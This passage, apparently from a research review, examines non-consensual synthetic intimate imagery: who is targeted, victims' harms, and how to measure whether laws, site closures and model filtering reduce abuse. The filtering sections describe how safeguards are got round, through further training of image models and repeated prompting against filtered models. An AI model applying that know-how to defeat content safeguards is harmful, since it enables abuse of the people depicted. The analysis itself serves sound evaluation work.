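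For Grok, Fontana and colleagues' model classed 25.1% of the targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals. Its labels matched the researchers' final judgment only 52% of the time, and the researchers often disagreed with each other before settling on one. They call the 22.7% conservative because the model put some private individuals in other categories, but that holds only if the opposite mistake was rarer, and they do not report that it was. The data support the finding that private individuals were regularly targeted, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

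Some of the confusion over who counts as a celebrity reflects real ambiguity. Hawkins and colleagues found hundreds of "Celebrity" models with tags for YouTube, Twitch or TikTok, and Cui and colleagues set the threshold for an influencer at 10,000 followers. A student with 12,000 followers, who is unlikely to have a lawyer or a publicist, is a celebrity by that rule but a private person by the rules of MrDeepfakes.

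Most of the apparent shift in targets from celebrities to private people therefore comes from researchers looking in new places. Some real change is still very likely, because face swaps and adapters worked best with many pictures of the target, while newer tools need only one. None of these studies applies one definition to the same forum in different years, which would be the strongest test.

Adapters of named people on model hosts mainly affect women who are already famous, so removing them would do little for private victims. General-purpose open models can affect both famous and private people. Cui and colleagues' detector attributed 70.7% of the request board's videos of private people to the Wan family, compared with 61.0% of its celebrity videos, and such a video can be made from a single photograph.

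### What hotlines can count

Hotline figures come from people or companies that noticed something and reported it. The main American hotline for children is the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. According to Medeiros and colleagues, it received over 30,000 reports in 2025 about users who had tried to generate child sexual abuse material by uploading images or writing prompts.

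These are reports of attempts, so the number of victims could be lower. A service may have refused the request, a written prompt need not involve any real child, and one persistent user can cause several reports. The number could also be higher, because a single report may cover pictures of a whole class.

Such attempts should be counted separately from other reports that mention AI. A company that checks its training data may find old photographs of abuse and report them, and those reports are related to AI even though nobody generated anything. If one large company started checking a huge dataset, the total for "AI-related" reports could multiply within months. The 30,000 figure avoids this problem because it covers only attempts to generate material. Anyone comparing the larger NCMEC totals from different years would first have to subtract the reports about training data.

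Hotlines for removing images have other limits. The Internet Watch Foundation deals with material showing child abuse, and the same child may appear in many of the images it finds. StopNCII, which helps adults block intimate images, can act only when a victim knows about an image and asks for help. Its caseload can grow simply because more people have heard of it.

These counts can't show whether open or closed models create more victims, because no company sees what people do with an open model on their own computers. If users moved from a closed service to open models, the number of reported attempts would fall even if the number of children depicted stayed the same.

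## Harm: what the imagery does to the people depicted

Harm here means damage to the life of the person depicted, such as depression, a lost job or a broken friendship. It differs from offence, which anyone who sees the picture can feel, and from illegality, which can vary by jurisdiction even when the effect on the victim is the same. Risk is the chance of future harm. A picture on a former boyfriend's laptop creates a risk that he will post it, but if the woman knows about the file and loses sleep over it, she has already been harmed.

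Most of the evidence comes from interviews and questionnaires about image-based abuse in general. The literature review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* describes research on patterns of deepfake victimisation as scant, and notes that studies often group these cases with other kinds of image-based abuse. Victims also rarely know which model made a picture, so this research can't show whether open models harm each victim more than closed models do.

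### What victims of image-based abuse report

*It's Torture for the Soul* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews with 75 victims of image-based abuse, 25 each in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, held between November 2017 and July 2018. Sixty-seven were women and 51 were under 30. Many said the abuse split their lives into a before and an after. Most said the harm felt endless, because someone could find or repost the images at any time. One woman changed her hair and deliberately gained weight so that people wouldn't recognise her. A man checked his phone so compulsively that his work suffered. Others cut off their friends or left social media, and one woman took an overdose after someone threatened to release her images.

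Very few of the 75 had been depicted in altered images. The researchers recruited mainly through social media advertisements and word of mouth, and a few participants came from support organisations. People whose lives had been severely disrupted were probably the most willing to talk. The interviews are good evidence of what the harm can be like, but they can't show how common it is.

The 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues covered five forms of image-based abuse. Among adults who had experienced any of them, 61.4% reported at least one resulting harm and 33.4% reported damage to their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental health harm, which works out to roughly 42% of female victims and 25% of male victims. They were also twice as likely as men to say that the perpetrator had abused them in other ways.

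The list of harms had no option for "no impact". Some unaffected people wrote this under "other", and such responses made up 74% of the 274 written answers the researchers coded. Others may have ticked a minor harm because nothing else fitted, which would make the 61.4% too high. Among the 957 victims in an earlier survey that Umbach and colleagues cite, 38.9% reported neutral or positive feelings. Severe harm is therefore common but not universal among people who know about the abuse, and the typical case is probably milder than the interviews suggest.

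### Living with a convincing fake

The closest study of synthetic imagery, *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews in June 2024 with 15 Australian victims, 11 of them women. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) is not independent evidence because it uses the same interviews. A recruitment company found the participants in its research database, so they did not need to have sought help first. But the study accepted anyone who had experienced a manipulated sexual image, or a threat to make one, so some cases may have involved ordinary photo editing.

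Participants described anxiety, shame, depression and heavy drinking. Someone had put fake pictures of one woman on a subscription page in her name. Her manager had followed the page and told her he thought it was a side business. Another dreaded background checks by employers, and a youth worker in a small town feared that a complaint about the pictures would threaten her job. These accounts are mostly about the fear of losing work, and 15 interviews can't show how often victims lose it.

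The youth worker left social media and became anxious in rooms full of people, and her mother received messages about the images. Another participant stayed single for years and wondered why any partner would want a photograph of her. The abuse can also damage the relationships of people who are not in the images. In *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, Le and Döring (2026) analysed 134 Reddit posts about specific cases and found that bystanders had written 45.5% of them. Some of these bystanders were women who had discovered that their partners were making sexual images of people they both knew. People often post on Reddit because they want advice, so these cases are probably more distressing or complicated than average.

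With synthetic imagery, a blackmailer can also extort someone who has never taken a nude photograph, by making a picture or just threatening to. The victim may not be able to tell whether anyone else has it. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, 14.5% of all respondents said someone had threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them, but the question did not separate real images from synthetic ones. The youth worker also received threats that people would come to her workplace and kill her mother. The woman who dreaded background checks saw that many of her existing followers had tried to join a fake account in her name. She also feared that men who thought such images might be real would assume she was sexually available and approach her in person.

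Victims then have to get the images removed, often through reporting systems that research cited by Fontana and colleagues found opaque and hostile. For every response that Umbach and colleagues asked about, including requests to websites, more of the people who tried it found it unhelpful than helpful. Even when a request succeeds, the victim doesn't know whether someone has saved a copy. There seems to be no good estimate of how much time or money victims spend on this, although it is one of the easier harms to count.

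### Pupils and women in public life

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites the best-known figure for pupils, a finding by the American non-profit Thorn that 84% of teenagers and young adults recognise that deepfake nudes harm the people shown. This figure measures opinion, and most respondents had presumably never been depicted. The paper also reports that victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image, but that it is not yet clear whether they show a distinct pattern of trauma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which 17 American educators expressed growing concern about the problem.

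A girl whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her has to see them every school day, so the harm could well be worse than if only strangers online had seen it. Schools already record attendance and transfers, so researchers could compare how these records change after an incident for affected pupils and for their classmates. This would reveal more than another survey of teachers.

Researchers have documented the targeting of women in public life much better than its consequences. Ding and colleagues describe a chilling effect in which victims retreat from online spaces for fear of harassment. This is plausible, and victims in both interview studies did retreat, but most of them were not public figures. Nobody appears to have tested whether politicians post less, avoid interviews or leave office sooner after someone circulates fake pictures of them, though much of the necessary data is public.

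The harm depends heavily on how other people react. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) found that women expected blame and social punishment even when everyone knew the content was fake, and that many preferred silence to a legal complaint. A student whose family would punish her for a picture that only a dozen people have seen may be in much more danger than a politician who has a press office and can publicly deny one.

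### Whether a fake hurts less than a real image

A synthetic image does not expose the victim's actual body, which may give her some comfort, and it need not involve betrayal by a partner she trusted with a photograph. But she could not have prevented it by being careful, and the maker can show her doing things she has never done.

The person depicted may also have to prove that the image is fake. Several of the Australian participants described this as a separate burden, and one dreaded having to explain to a male police officer that the body was not hers. The man who sent her the pictures had insisted they were real and told her that nobody else would know. Victims of leaked real images can also face disbelief and blame, but they do not have to prove that the event in the picture never happened.

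Telling viewers that an image is fake has limited benefit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites an experiment in which warning labels raised the share of participants who detected AI-made videos of a public figure from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Even perfect labels would leave much of the harm in place, because the humiliation doesn't depend on anyone being deceived. An essay published by Creatives Unite, *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, compares the humiliation to the fear that lingers after a horror film, even though the viewer knows it was fiction. The victim knows the body is invented, but the feeling persists because the picture looks like her.

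This evidence does not establish whether real or synthetic images do more harm on average. McGlynn and colleagues found that the type of abuse did not determine how badly people suffered, but they had too few cases of altered images to compare them with other types. Flynn and colleagues used their interviews and earlier literature to list harms that the two forms share and features specific to synthetic imagery, but they did not interview a comparison group of people whose real images had leaked.

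Umbach and colleagues may already have the data to compare victims whose most significant experience involved only an altered image with those whose experience involved only a real one. They asked victims which acts that experience involved and what harm followed, but published the harms for all five forms together. Comparing the two groups would be a useful first test, though they would still differ in other ways, because former partners are more likely to have real photographs and an abusive relationship causes harm of its own.

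### Images that nobody shares

The dispute over private creation is hardest to settle when the person depicted never finds out about the image. McGlynn and colleagues distinguish the wrong, a violation of someone's dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy, from the harm that may follow. On this view, people have a right to decide whether others make sexual images of them, and violating it wrongs them even if nothing else happens. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) similarly treats generation itself as an invasion of sexual privacy, because the maker exploits the person's sexual identity for personal gratification.

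Hidden cameras are the natural comparison. If a man secretly films a woman undressing, watches the video once and deletes it, most people would say he has wronged her, even though she never learns of it. An opponent can reply that the video reveals something private about her body, whereas the AI image shows an invented body. A defender of the privacy argument therefore has to argue that using her recognisable likeness violates her privacy even when the picture reveals nothing true about her.

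But few people think that a private fantasy wrongs the person in it, and McGlynn and Toparlak's reply that a file can leak doesn't cover a picture that the maker deletes immediately. Another answer is that a realistic picture is made deliberately and exists outside the maker's mind, while a fantasy is often involuntary and nobody else could ever see it. This is more convincing, though it would also seem to condemn a skilled pencil drawing. Anyone who wants to ban the AI image and permit the drawing has to rely on how realistic each one is, which is a matter of degree.

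Some victims are untroubled by images that stay private. A Dutch woman told Umbach and colleagues that a man still had footage of her, but that she did not consider it a problem because it had never come out. Her answer is evidence about harm, but it doesn't settle whether he had a right to keep the footage. Private creation may also affect women who have never been depicted, if knowing how easy it is makes them afraid. In a survey of 1,403 British adults cited in the 2025 safety report, women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target, though much of that fear is presumably about images being shared.

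The argument that making intimate images of people without their consent is wrong, even if the images are never shared, is strong for realistic images. But a thousand undiscovered images on one man's computer may have caused no distress, even though each violates consent. Counts of generated images, including estimates of what people make with open models at home, therefore can't be used to measure psychological harm.

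### How the public judges creation, sharing and viewing

Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 people in the United States how acceptable it would be for someone to make deepfakes of them without consent, in scenarios that included sexual acts. Respondents strongly opposed creation and opposed sharing even more, but some found it more acceptable to seek the content out. Answers also varied with respondents' gender, views on sexual consent and relationship to the imagined creator. Flynn and colleagues (2025) reported that people who accepted the creation of such content most often said it seemed to do no harm.

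Tolerance for viewing the imagery is a problem because an audience gives people a reason to post it. The people depicted may also experience each new view as a continuation of the abuse, as some participants in McGlynn and colleagues' study did.

People also judge private creation less harshly in larger studies. Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States for *It's still abuse*. Respondents strongly condemned the abuse overall, but considered images less unacceptable when they were for personal use rather than distribution, and when they showed celebrities rather than intimate partners. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes British research in which men saw less harm when the victim was a celebrity, but women did not.

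These judgments also depend on who the victim is. *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,925 adults in the same three countries saw computer-generated nudes, with the race and sex of the supposed victim varied. Participants thought the women were harmed more than the men. American participants thought the creation of an image harmed a Black woman less than a white or East Asian woman. Nothing in the scenarios justified that difference, which is a good reason not to use public opinion to measure severity. Public opinion may still predict whether a victim's friends, employer or local police will take her seriously.

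### Why severity is hard to measure

Researchers usually meet victims only after the abuse, so they don't know how those people were doing before it. This matters because victims were often already more vulnerable. Just under a third of McGlynn and colleagues' participants had experienced the abuse alongside domestic abuse. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, 38.5% of LGBTQ+ respondents had experienced image-based abuse, compared with 20.5% of others. LGBTQ+ people also have higher rates of depression for other reasons.

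One study that Umbach and colleagues review found that women whose intimate images had been shared were more than twice as likely as other women to show depression or anxiety. A comparison like this can't separate the effect of the images from pre-existing differences in age, relationships or earlier abuse. For example, 40% of victims and 20% of non-victims might be depressed. If 30% of the victims would have been depressed anyway because of those differences, the images account for ten percentage points, not twenty.

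The number of images or viewers is a poor measure of severity. One picture sent to a victim's employer may do more damage than 500 on an obscure forum, and a picture seen by 10,000 strangers may trouble her less than the same picture seen by her father. The harm can also rise and fall for years as copies reappear, but an interview measures it at only one point in time.

Standard questionnaires would at least make studies comparable. The PHQ-9 scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 27, and the PCL-5 scores twenty symptoms of post-traumatic stress from 0 to 80. Clinicians have validated both in many groups, but not in people depicted in synthetic imagery. The PCL-5 may fit this abuse imperfectly because it measures reactions to a past event, whereas a victim who keeps searching for new copies may be responding sensibly to a continuing threat. Flynn and colleagues suggest that "continuous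 traumatic stress", a concept developed for people living with political violence, describes such a victim's experience better.

Flynn and colleagues also call for studies that follow victims over time. The most informative design would begin before the abuse, and the cheapest way to do that is to add a few questions to a large household survey that already measures the same people's mental health every year. If 30,000 adults took part and 0.5% of them learned of a synthetic image in a given year, researchers would have earlier scores for 150 new victims. They could then detect an average worsening of a little over one point on the PHQ-9, assuming that changes in scores have a standard deviation of about five points. Asking the same questions about real images would also provide the missing comparison between the two forms of abuse.

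## Reduction: what would show that an intervention worked

An intervention reduces abuse if less of it happens than would have happened otherwise, even if the total rises. If people posted 1,000 synthetic intimate images on a forum last month and would have posted 1,500 this month, an intervention that keeps the number to 1,200 has prevented 300. This kind of imagery has spread quickly, so a simple before-and-after comparison tends to make useful interventions look useless. It can also make a useless intervention look effective if the forum was already losing users.

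### Outputs, compliance and displacement

Companies and governments mostly publish outputs, which are counts of their own actions, such as removals, bans, fines and arrests. Outputs can rise because there is more abuse to act on. Suppose a platform's users post 1,000 abusive images in one year and moderators remove 200. The next year users post 3,000 and moderators remove 900. Removals have more than quadrupled, and moderators now catch 30% of the images instead of 20%, but the number of each year's images left online has grown from 800 to 2,100.

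Compliance, meaning that a company follows the rule, is closer to what victims care about, but it can also leave the amount of abuse unchanged. Threads on 4chan disappear within days, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think removal requests there are probably too slow to have much effect. Even if the site obeyed every request, an image would stay up for about as long as before.

An outcome is a change in the abuse itself, such as fewer images, fewer people depicted, a smaller audience or less harm to each victim. These can change independently. If a search engine stops listing a site, the site's audience may fall sharply while the same people keep making images.

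Displacement complicates any outcome measured in one place. If closing a site ends 1,000 posts a week there but 700 move elsewhere, the net reduction is 300. Past closures give good reason to expect some displacement. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned the original face-swap forum in 2018. That same year, two large sites for sex advertisements closed within two weeks of the U.S. Congress passing laws against online sex trafficking. Research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites rose significantly within months.

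Moving to another tool or site usually takes money or effort, though. In May 2022, Google banned the training of deepfake models on Colab, its service for running code on Google's computers. Han and colleagues found that MrDeepfakes members were soon sharing workarounds, but that some complained about the cost of buying their own hardware. They suspect that such bans turn away people with less money or skill. Their evidence is anecdotal, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who loses one tool or site finds another.

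### The synthetic control method

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention, so researchers estimate it from cases the intervention did not affect. A single case is rarely a good match, so the synthetic control method uses a weighted average of several. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method with the effect of German reunification on incomes in West Germany. The comparison was a weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%). This average had closely tracked West German incomes for the thirty years before 1990.

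The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Researchers choose them using only data from before the intervention, so that the blend matches the target's earlier path as closely as possible. The estimate is then:

effect = actual value − weighted average of the controls

In this invented example, a new law targets a forum for synthetic intimate imagery. Forums P and Q host other kinds of pornography, and the best match for the targeted forum is three quarters of P plus one quarter of Q.

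| Week | Posts in P | Posts in Q | Synthetic control | Posts in the target forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the law) | 80 | 160 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 (before) | 100 | 140 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 (before) | 90 | 170 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 (after) | 120 | 200 | 140 | 115 |

Posts in the target forum rose from 110 to 115 a week, but the blend suggests they would have reached 140 without the law. The estimated effect of the law is therefore 25 fewer posts a week.

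To judge whether a gap like this could be chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each control forum as though the law had targeted it. These are placebo tests, because the law did nothing to those forums. For each forum, they divide the average squared error after the date by the average squared error before it. If the blend typically missed by 10 posts before and 50 after, the ratio is 2,500 ÷ 100, or 25. The p-value is the share of all forums, including the real target, whose ratio is at least as high as the target's. With nine controls and one target, the p-value cannot be lower than 1 in 10. Most of the studies surveyed in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) had only a few dozen controls.

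A low p-value shows that the target diverged unusually far from its blend. We can attribute that divergence to the intervention only if the intervention didn't affect the controls, people didn't react to it in advance, and nothing else affected the target alone at about the same time.

### The House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes

On 28 April 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The Senate had already passed it and the president had indicated he would sign it, so the vote made it almost certain to become law.

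MrDeepfakes shut down within a week. Han and colleagues report that it was among the world's 10,000 most popular websites in July 2024. A shutdown notice was on its home page on Sunday, 4 May, according to CBS News's *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. The notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), began "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and added that the site had lost data and would not return.

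The timing suggests that the provider left because of the vote, but nobody has established that. 404 Media could not determine why the site had closed (*Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*). Pressure from journalists' 2025 investigations, which linked the site to a particular man, may also have contributed.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used these events to test whether a new law and the loss of a major site would suppress synthetic intimate imagery elsewhere. They treated the vote and the closure as a single intervention and counted weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. The counts cover 48 weeks, 23 of them after the vote.

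- **Site A** is a large forum with a section for fakes and deepfakes. The people depicted there must be adults and meet some test of public prominence. The controls were the site's other sections.
- **Site B** is an imageboard where uploaders choose the categories for their own posts. The researchers studied three of these categories, "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities", and used the other 65 as controls.
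- **4chan** has a board for adult requests, which the researchers compared with its other adult boards.

They withheld the names of the first two sites to avoid sending them visitors. For those sites they also counted newly active contributors, meaning accounts that had posted nothing in the previous two months. They could count only posts on 4chan because its users are anonymous.

| What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap from the synthetic control | Rank in the placebo tests | p-value |
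|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, posts in the fakes section | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B, "Fakes" posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, posts on the request board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

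Over the whole study, the weekly average was roughly 1,500 posts in site A's fakes section, 900 in site B's AI category and 10,000 on the 4chan board. The gaps are therefore about half, a ninth and a third of normal activity, respectively. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the combined intervention mainly moved activity to other sites rather than suppressing it. Fontana and colleagues cite the study more narrowly, as evidence that the new law did not suppress activity in the forums studied.

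There is good evidence for the narrower reading, that the vote did not scare off a large share of the people posting this material. If it had, at least one of the three sites should show a clear fall, and none does. The evidence is much weaker that the intervention caused the increases, or that total activity did not fall.

### Did the vote and the closure cause the increases?

Site A's fakes section began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and seven before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been following the bill and moved early. They also suggest Britain's Online Safety Act as a possible cause, which required websites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. When they reran the analysis with that starting date, the average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week.

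Abadie recommends this kind of backdating when people may have reacted early. Here it shows that the increase was real, but it can't identify the cause. MrDeepfakes was still running in March, so its closure can't have started the increase.

The 4chan result has a different problem, which is that the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April and returned three days before the vote. A backlog of requests can't explain much of the increase, because the board would have missed only roughly 16,000 posts during the outage, while the gap adds up to about 76,000 over the 23 weeks. A lasting change in who uses the site could explain more. If regulars on the other adult boards moved elsewhere during the outage and stayed there, the control would be too low for months and the request board would seem to have grown.

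The p-value for 4chan is also weak evidence. A target would come first of ten by chance one time in ten, which would not normally count as statistically significant. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because 0.100 is the lowest p-value the test could produce. By that rule, coming first of two would also be significant, with a p-value of 0.5.

The gap of 3,294 counts every post, including replies, so it is not the number of extra requests for synthetic imagery. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro labelled the text of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% were such requests. The board averaged about 12 posts per thread. If the extra posts came in threads of the usual length, they would represent about 280 new threads a week, around 240 of them requests for synthetic imagery. They could also have come entirely from longer conversations in existing threads.

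Better AI tools are a simpler explanation for much of the growth on all three sites. The controls were other kinds of pornography, so they could account for anything that affected a whole site, such as a holiday or an advertising campaign, but not for something that affected only AI imagery. The release of a tool like Alibaba's Wan would raise posting in a deepfake section without changing activity in a section for amateur photographs. The method would then attribute the tool's effect to whatever date the researchers had chosen.

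Site B's results fit this explanation better than they fit migration. MrDeepfakes specialised in face-swap videos of celebrities, so migration should have increased posts in "Fakes" or "Celebrities", but neither category grew significantly. The growth was in "AI-generated", a recently introduced label that also covers pictures of people who don't exist. Posts there fell slightly until mid-June and then rose, which is late for people who lost their usual site in early May. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that some uploaders may also just have changed how they labelled their posts.

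Migration also does not explain the requests on 4chan well. Most of them seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates, whom MrDeepfakes officially did not allow. Site A, which has a rule about prominence, is the most natural destination for people who make celebrity fakes, but the rise there began too early for migration to explain it.

The choice of controls could bias the estimates in either direction. The Act covers real intimate images as well as synthetic ones, and several of the control sections probably contain some real ones, because they share material from paid accounts or pictures taken by voyeurs. If the vote made users of those sections more cautious, posting there fell and the gap overstates the growth in fakes. If former MrDeepfakes users also started posting in the control sections, the gap is too small. *A robust regression approach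 to synthetic control with interference* (2024) adapts the method to tolerate some affected controls, provided more than half are unaffected. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have released their data, so other researchers could try this version on it.

Even a perfect estimate of the combined effect would not let the study separate the law's effect from the closure's. A gap of 737 posts a week at site A could mean that the law had no effect and the closure sent 737 posts there. It could also mean that the law deterred 300 posts a week while the closure sent 1,037. These possibilities have opposite implications for legislators.

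The study also tested very little of the law. Platforms did not have to remove images on request until May 2026, well after the data end, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of removals on any of the three sites. Their result covers only the announcement of the law and the first months of its criminal penalties. It is a good reason not to expect people to stop just because Congress passed a law, but it does not show whether the full Act works.

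### Did total activity fall?

People could move to any of the three sites after MrDeepfakes closed. The researchers did not measure how much activity MrDeepfakes lost, so they can't tell whether the gains elsewhere exceeded the loss. If its members had been posting 1,500 items a week and the three sites gained a combined 800, total posting would have fallen by 700 items a week, even though every site in the study grew.

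A rough check suggests that the gains were larger than MrDeepfakes's own activity. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over its lifetime, or about 130 a week over seven years. Site A's gain alone is more than five times that, and the three significant gains in posts add up to 4,134 a week, or about 31 times as many. On these figures, most of the growth can't be activity that moved from MrDeepfakes.

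That average is probably far too low for 2025. The total doesn't match its cited source, Han and colleagues, who reported roughly 43,000 videos and 43,350 forum posts. Their data also end in late 2023, when the site was less than six years old and still growing quickly. If three quarters of the videos arrived in the last two years before the count, the site was receiving about 310 videos a week. If that rate had doubled again by 2025, it would be 620, and if forum posts grew in the same way, the site would have been receiving more than 1,200 items a week. The loss would then be larger than the combined gain of 840 posts at site A and in site B's AI category.

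The sites' activity counts also use units that aren't equivalent. A single video on MrDeepfakes could take days of work, while a post on 4chan may be one line of text. Across the whole of site A's forum, posts contain an average of nearly nine images, videos or links. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's statement that each site recorded more activity in a year than MrDeepfakes did in seven is true of their counts, but a unit of activity doesn't represent the same amount of abuse on every site.

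Contributor numbers offer a second check. Site A's gap of 111 newly active accounts a week adds up to about 2,600 over the 23 weeks, more than the 1,880 accounts that had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepfakes by late 2023. Some accounts may be counted more than once, because an account that returns after two months away counts as "newly active" again. MrDeepfakes also had around 611,000 registered forum profiles, so some people who had only watched videos there may have started posting at site A. These figures suggest that uploaders moving from MrDeepfakes don't account for the whole gap, but a large migration is still possible.

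Researchers could measure the migration more directly by following the uploaders. On MrDeepfakes, 657 accounts had supplied over 95% of the videos, and many of them had a reputation to protect and customers to keep, so they had reason to use the same name elsewhere. Counting how many reappeared on other sites, and how much they posted there, would show more about displacement than the total number of posts on any forum. In 2024, a staff member told the community that a ban would be a chance to stop and do something else. If even a few dozen of the most productive uploaders did so, the closure may have prevented many videos that nobody else made in their place.

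The audience could have shrunk even if production did not. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that their counts understate the growth in total engagement, but they have no data on viewing. MrDeepfakes was open to anyone and easy to find through a search engine, while site A hides its fakes section from visitors without an account, so the same video could well reach fewer people on site A. But site A appears to ignore removal requests, so a victim who finds a video of herself there has less chance of getting it taken down.

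Traffic to nudify services, a separate outcome, did not fall. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading websites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. There is no control series, so we cannot tell whether visits would have grown faster without the Act. Visits to the main address of one well-known service were more than twice their earlier monthly average, but much of that increase may have come from customers who switched from competitors. Tracking only that service could therefore overstate the growth in overall traffic.

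### Criteria for judging an intervention

The problems with this study are common to most attempts to measure a reduction in abuse, and they suggest what better evidence would look like. Credible evidence that an intervention worked should meet these criteria:

1. **It measures abuse.** The count should be of images, people depicted, views or harm. Removals, fines and arrests show only that someone acted.
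2. **The definition stays the same.** A new label, a broader search or a better detector can create a rise or a fall on its own.
3. **There is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.** The comparison should match the target closely over a long period beforehand, and it should respond to new AI tools in the same way. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a checklist for studies of this kind, also covers whether the result survives leaving out the most heavily weighted controls.
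4. **The timing fits.** The change should follow the date when the measure actually took effect, and no other large event should fall in the same weeks. Spring 2025 fails this badly, since Civitai also tightened its rules then.
5. **The researchers looked at the likely destinations.** They should measure the loss at the target and the gains elsewhere in the same units.
6. **The effect is large enough to matter and lasts.** A drop that disappears after a month may only reflect the time people need to find a new site.

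Few interventions against synthetic intimate imagery have evidence that meets all six criteria, and the criteria don't matter equally in every case. Abadie notes that a single series can be enough to detect a large short-term effect. If a chatbot produces thousands of abusive images a day and the number drops to almost nothing on the day its owner blocks them, the drop is enough to show that the block worked on that chatbot, without a synthetic control. It doesn't show where the chatbot's users went. A 10% fall over six months is much harder to interpret, because new tools, changes in labelling or a few prolific users losing interest could each produce a change of that size.

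## Technical measures in models, photographs and detection

Developers can try to prevent synthetic intimate imagery by selecting the training data, editing the finished weights, or filtering a running service's inputs and outputs. Other people can alter photographs before posting them, or look for fakes and copies afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests, which typically give a model a fixed list of prompts and count the prohibited images it produces. A better score means fewer victims only if would-be abusers use the model in the form tested and have no alternative.

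### Filtering the training data

An image generator is bad at drawing things missing from its training images. Developers can therefore use a classifier to score those images for nudity and remove any above a threshold. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, using a filter from LAION, the group that had compiled the images. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for images matching three explicit words. They found at least 179,345 matches for the unfiltered 1.x models, more than 300,000 for SDXL, and 128 for the 2.x models.

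Because version 2 was unpopular for all uses, these raw counts greatly exaggerate the filter's effect. The filter also did not prevent all nudity. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 still drew nude figures for some prompts that specified clothes, because the prompts also named an artist known for erotic work. SDXL produced safe images for the same kind of prompt, yet it ended up with a much higher ratio of sexual to other variants than version 2. A model's behaviour at release is evidently a poor guide to what people will do with it after further training.

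Alibaba's filtering of Wan is harder to assess. The only sentence about it in Wan's technical report states that the company scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material. Kamachee and colleagues asked for details and got no reply. Cui and colleagues note that users can still train Wan to produce sexual content. Wan's popularity on 4chan is consistent with either a weak filter or a strong one whose effect users later reversed.

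The most careful experiment on filtering, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), examined a recommendation from child-safety groups that developers remove pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. The groups recommend this because models can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in for abuse material, a child wearing glasses.

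They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best one found 93.9% of the children in a hand-labelled sample of about 10,000 pictures, but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. At that detection rate, filtering a dataset of billions of pictures would still leave millions of pictures of children in it.

They then trained models from scratch on full and filtered versions of two public datasets, and people judged the results. With a filtered model, a user needed at most 12 prompts to have a high probability of getting the target picture. This follows from simple arithmetic:

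chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If filtering cuts the chance of success on one attempt from 80% to 23%, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success rises only from 2 to 12. Each attempt takes seconds on a suitable computer.

Filtering children out of the training data made the children in the models' pictures look at least six years older. But further training by users removed most of that protection, and could enable even a model whose training data had contained no children to depict them. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give closed models limited protection and open models none. Filtering also affected ordinary users, because the filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds or young women.

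The experiment's numbers don't transfer directly to imagery of adults. A developer trying to protect adults would filter out nudity, whereas the experiment left glasses in the training data, so a user of a nudity-filtered model would have more to add back. Developers can't simply remove adults instead, because an earlier team that trained a model without any pictures of people couldn't get it to draw a person at all, which few customers would accept.

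### Removing concepts from a trained model

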